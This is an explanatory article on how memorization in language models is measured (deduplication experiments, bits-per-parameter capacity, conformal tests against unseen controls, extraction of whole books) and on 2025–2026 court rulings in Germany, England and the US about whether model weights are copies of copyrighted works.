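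Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether models can reproduce only text they were trained on. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token training sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

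Most of these completions can be explained by similar text that remained in the training data. One deleted sequence came from a genealogy site's page about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from, and the site has the same page for many other surnames. Liu and colleagues searched for close variants of a random selection of the deleted sequences that the models could still complete, and found some for every one. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with these sequences, which removed about 31% of the training data, the models completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a small OLMo 2 model and likewise noted that much of the text the model could complete was licences and other boilerplate.

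In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned models on damaged copies of a recent text, replacing about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model could then complete the original word for word, although no copy contained a long stretch of it.

Cooper and colleagues replied that near-duplicates of training text should count as training text. On this view, the model that completes the McSweeney page has memorized the template, so the completion is not a counterexample. Liu and colleagues' search supports this reading, as they too found no completions that went beyond nearby text and recognizable patterns. They mainly criticized defining training data by exact overlap. Their result still matters to a developer who deletes a work from the training data, because the model may reproduce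 the work from excerpts and altered copies.

### Measuring memorization in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to subtract prediction from the measurement. A text that a model gives probability q can be encoded in about log₂(1/q) bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

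unintended memorization = log₂(probability under the trained model) − log₂(probability under the reference model)

A negative result counts as zero. If the trained model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and the reference gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the trained model holds 80 bits about that passage. The correct answer to a sum would score close to zero, because a good reference model also gives it a high probability. Using a reference takes much less computation than retraining models, as counterfactual memorization requires, but the result depends on the choice of reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the same passages, so any memorization by the reference would lower the score.

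"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) measured the most a model can store by training small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random token sequences. Random sequences contain no general patterns, so anything a model stores about them is memorized. The amount memorized rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 20-million-parameter model could hold about 9 megabytes of random data.

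This figure measures capacity, not how much of its training text a large model has stored. If it held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the capacity would be about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 7 terabytes of text such a model may be trained on. The model could not store all of that text, but it could easily store many whole books if training repeated them often enough.

Morris and colleagues also ran the prefix test on models trained on deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, and the researchers concluded that all the remaining successes came from generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages may have included near-duplicates of training text, and that a negative result for one method does not undermine positive results from another. The finding also applies narrowly, because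 models memorize repeated passages most and deduplication had removed them. But comparing seen with unseen passages is the right kind of check, and Cooper and colleagues turned it into a formal test.

### A threshold from unseen text

The 2022 comparison with GPT-2 estimated ordinary prediction by giving the same passages to a different model. Cooper and colleagues keep the model the same and change the passages. Their test has four steps:

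1. Choose the passages to test, and a set of controls: non-members from the same type of source, in the same format and of the same length.
2. Score both groups in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the true suffix given the preceding 50 tokens.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α. With N controls, calculate K = α(N + 1), rounded down, and take the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
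4. Claim that a passage is memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

With 19 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, K is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the threshold is the highest control score. A tested passage that was a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 20. With 18 controls, K rounds down to 0 and no claim at the 5% level is possible. This is called a conformal test, and it uses the same p-value that Majhi and Bagchi applied to images.

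The test needs no special rule against "repeat this sentence" prompts, because they raise the scores of members and controls alike, and the threshold rises with them. But the error rate applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 non-members at the 5% level should expect about 50 false claims.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and, as controls, 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. The first two rows of the table use greedy decoding, which gives only a yes or no for each passage, so the controls give a single false-positive rate, or floor. The last two rows use exact probabilities under top-40 sampling, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

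| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| **Members reproduced by greedy decoding** | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| **False-positive floor** | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| **Probability threshold** | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| **Members above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate** | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced unseen controls at about a quarter of the rate for members, so a study of members alone would have overstated memorization considerably. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. Short suffixes give a higher raw rate, but long ones give more evidence of memorization once prediction is accounted for. A model can often guess ten tokens, so a short suffix is evidence of memorization only if the model is almost certain to produce it. An unseen 50-token suffix is so improbable that even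 a probability of one in 100,000 suggests memorization.

The results depend heavily on clean controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that the model had probably seen. When Cooper and colleagues removed them, the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes at the strictest possible setting rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Testing a single book

A court or an author may want to know how much of a particular book a model has memorized. A book is not a random sample from a population, so the conformal test and its error rate do not apply. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each book with one that the same author published after the model was trained. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) with his *The Secret of Secrets* (2025).

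They moved a 100-token window through both books in small steps and computed the probability of the second 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They removed quotations of older works from the later book and used its highest remaining probability as the threshold. They then calculated what share of the earlier book's characters fell within at least one suffix whose probability exceeded that threshold.

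For Llama 3.1 70B, this share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window passed in a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, although the book came from the same training collection as the others. The researchers based the thresholds on the highest score in one comparison book, and a different book might have led to higher thresholds. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when they required scores 100,000 times the threshold.

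The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage can count as memorized and still almost never appear. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% allowing up to five token edits. Even these figures assume that the user supplies the 50 tokens before each passage, so they do not measure how much of the book a user could get by asking for it.

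### Extractable memorization redefined

Because of this gap, Cooper and colleagues proposed a new definition. A passage is extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

- Its score is above the threshold set by a matched comparison.
- A fixed procedure produces it within n queries with probability at least 1 − δ, where the researcher states n and δ in advance.

For *The Da Vinci Code*, n was 100,000 and δ was 0.05. The new definition allows prompts taken from the training text itself, which the 2023 definition did not, so older and newer counts of "extractable" text are not comparable.

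Good controls do not always exist. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher testing the existing ones has to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose as controls. If those are harder to predict than a new Holmes story would be, the threshold will be too low and some claims of memorization will be false. Controls that contain training text raise the threshold and hide real memorization.

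A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because a different prompt, decoding method or score might reveal it.

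## 2023 to 2026: whether a model that memorized a work is a copy of it

Copyright law restricts copying, and a generative model can involve copying at three points. Developers copy works when they assemble training data. Users may receive copies in the model's outputs. The weights may also contain a copy of a work the model has memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley, a law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge training, and a growing number challenge outputs. Courts paid little attention to the weights until November 2025, when a German court and an English court reached opposite results within a week of each other.

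The status of the weights matters most to companies that release their models. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes the copyright unless a defence applies, even if nobody ever asks for the text. So does making another copy of the weights, for example when a business downloads an open-weight model to its own server. A company that keeps its weights private makes fewer copies and so risks lower damages, although its model may have memorized just as much. Any more than a trivial amount of protected text counts as a copy. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, as the New York Times has requested in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

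US law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A hard disk that stores a novel as 1s and 0s can therefore be a copy of the novel. An expert can point to the data on the disk that make up the novel, but nobody can generally do this with a model's weights. A claim that the weights contain a particular work therefore has to rest on what the model outputs.

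### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorization of 200 books. By its measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The clearest exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a 304-page book that Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly in full when given only the first few words.

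The researchers used beam search, which involves no randomness, so the same prompt gave the same text each time. The output was a 99.2% match with the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or were American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. The model also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nearly word for word when given only the book's first sentence.

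These results are stronger evidence than a prefix test, because the tester supplied only the opening and the model continued from its own output. Almost all of the text must therefore have come from the weights.

The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained its Llama models on it. Lemley and Cooper report that they tried opening passages of various lengths as prompts and never obtained a near-verbatim continuation. In one attempt the model wrote a different story in a similar voice. It used the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, though neither was in the prompt. The model had evidently learned about the novel, either from its text or from other people's writing about it.

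A result for one book is weak evidence about another book or another model. Even Llama 2 70B, an earlier model of the same size from the same company, had memorized less of *Harry Potter*. Testing every book is also impractical. The researchers used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated e-books that was only a small part of Llama's training data.

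Commercial systems add filters and other safeguards. Even so, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that some of their attempts to extract copyrighted books from deployed models recovered large parts almost word for word.

### The Munich rulings

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics, so the court had to decide whether the models had memorized them.

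GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, without letting it search the web. The answers contained altered but clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these outputs, partly by setting up versions of the chatbot instructed to act as experts on song lyrics. To show that a user can make a model output almost anything, OpenAI submitted a prompt with 13 small riddles whose answers, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court found that this example supported GEMA, because the riddles had led the model to the lyrics word by word, whereas GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence.

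This reasoning resembles the researchers' concern with "repeat this sentence" prompts, but the court did not use unseen lyrics as a comparison or calculate an error rate. For long passages of known training text, this omission probably matters little. The court also said that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely, but the evidence for this is weaker because the outputs differed from the originals. GEMA attributed the differences to randomness in decoding, while OpenAI called the outputs hallucinations. According to the judgment, OpenAI's API provides token probabilities, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

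German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to human senses, directly or indirectly. The Munich court compared memorized lyrics to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still counts as a copy. The court found it sufficient that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics, and did not require GEMA to locate a separate block of data in the weights. It added that a stored work is still a reproduction even if it is difficult to retrieve.

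OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers the copies developers make when they assemble training data. But it held that the exception does not cover memorized text, because a copy that remains in the weights serves no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

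On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose AI system generates music. In *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), it prohibited Suno from storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth as model parameters in Germany, where servers near the users hold copies of the model. GEMA's side had entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song and, by its own account, submitted the output that showed the copying most strikingly. GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing music. Because the submitted outputs were selected, they show that the model can reproduce a melody, but not how often it does.

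### The English ruling

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had claimed that Stability AI infringed its copyright by training the model on millions of its photographs. It dropped this claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples.

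Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the import and distribution of Stable Diffusion. English law restricts commercial dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an imported article whose making in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this description. It did not argue that the model was a copy of Getty's photographs or stored copies of them.

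The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore had to decide the narrow question of whether an article is an infringing copy if making it involved infringing copies but it never contained any (passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). She held that it is not. She wrote that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" during training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

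The judge was writing about Getty's works, and Getty had not asked her to find that the model had memorized any of them. Her statement would be wrong if applied to all of Stable Diffusion's training data, because researchers had extracted some of the training images from version 1.4 in 2023.

The two courts started from different facts. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the weights and held that this was a reproduction, while the London court worked from the position that the photographs were not in the weights. Differences in law also mattered, since English copyright did not reach training abroad and left Getty with a claim about imports. But the English judgment does not rule out in principle that a model could be an infringing copy. According to TechnoLlama's legal commentary *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith accepted that an "article" may be intangible. It remains open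 how an English court would treat a model from which a claimant had extracted its own works. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending in *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

### The position in the United States

As of August 2026, US courts had not decided whether a model that memorized a work contains a copy of it. Early plaintiffs argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation that needs permission) of everything in its training data. Courts have largely rejected that theory, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit over the use of books to train Llama, called it "nonsensical". That decision does not settle the narrower question, because the plaintiffs' theory applied to every book in the training data, memorized or not.

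In 2025 the *Kadrey* court held that Meta's training was fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission, but stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. One of those books was *Sandman Slim*, which Llama did not reproduce in Lemley and Cooper's test. Its author would have had much less evidence that the weights contained a copy than the owner of the rights to *Harry Potter* would.

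In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took a broad view of when a model is a copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, the Office reasoned that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything they contain is also a fixed copy. They point out that the Office cited no case in support. The Office's reasoning also leaves open how a court should determine what the weights contain.

### When stored information becomes a copy

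Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model that has memorized training data is a copy of those data in the legal sense. They describe regurgitation as a symptom of memorization, not its cause, because a model can output a long passage that is not in the prompt only if training has already encoded that passage in the weights. They do not claim that a model is a copy of everything it was trained on, since much of what it learns is general. The writer Ted Chiang had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

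Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue for separating memorization from copyright. Lemley and Cooper, who disagree, say the group stresses that nobody can read a work directly from the weights and that extraction depends on the prompt and on prior knowledge of the work. The group draws an analogy with brain scans, which may contain information about an image a person saw but yield a recognizable picture only after a separate system reconstructs it.

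Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether memorized text appears, not whether training stored it. The matched comparisons with unseen books support this, since the model gives unseen text a vanishingly small probability under the same kind of prompt. But evidence that a model stores a work does not settle whether the law should call the stored information a copy. On that question, Lemley and Cooper sympathize with Haviv and colleagues' position as policy but doubt that it is current US law, because courts have refused to require that a copy communicate the work to anyone.

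Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model. A word processor can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types it in, so nobody would say the program contains the play. A filing system returns the whole text when given only the document's name. A model that produces *Harry Potter* from a few opening words is much closer to the filing system, and they think a court would probably find a copy in it. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least based on current extraction methods.

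The hard cases are works that appear only once in, say, 1,000 attempts. The model did not store the other 999 outputs in advance, because it would then have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If it creates those outputs when prompted, it arguably creates the memorized one the same way. But the memorized text may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of 1 in 100 million, which sets it apart from them. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the law would probably not recognize a copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts, even though the model has memorized the work in the technical sense. This position is narrower than the one in *The Files are in the Computer*, which Cooper also co-wrote.

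The number of attempts needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding method. Lemley and Cooper note that beam search can often return a passage on the first attempt when sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 attempts. They do not propose a standard method or a maximum number of attempts.

Their test gives fairly clear answers for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, but not for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of that book than it would reproduce within 100,000 attempts per passage. The answer can also change as extraction methods improve. The Munich court avoided this problem by treating difficulty of retrieval as irrelevant, but under that approach a passage the model almost never outputs could still count as a copy.

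Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in *Kadrey v. Meta* and in suits against Stability AI and Anthropic, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. His prediction would help developers in the hard cases, but under it, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would count as a copy of several well-known books.

He and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying because it would make developers liable for copies that nobody may ever see, and would expose those who release their weights to greater damages merely because they distribute more copies. They would prefer a rule based only on outputs. Under current law, a developer whose model contains a copy could still argue fair use. The developer could also argue that the copy is too trivial to count if users cannot in practice retrieve it, although courts have not yet applied that doctrine to such a case.
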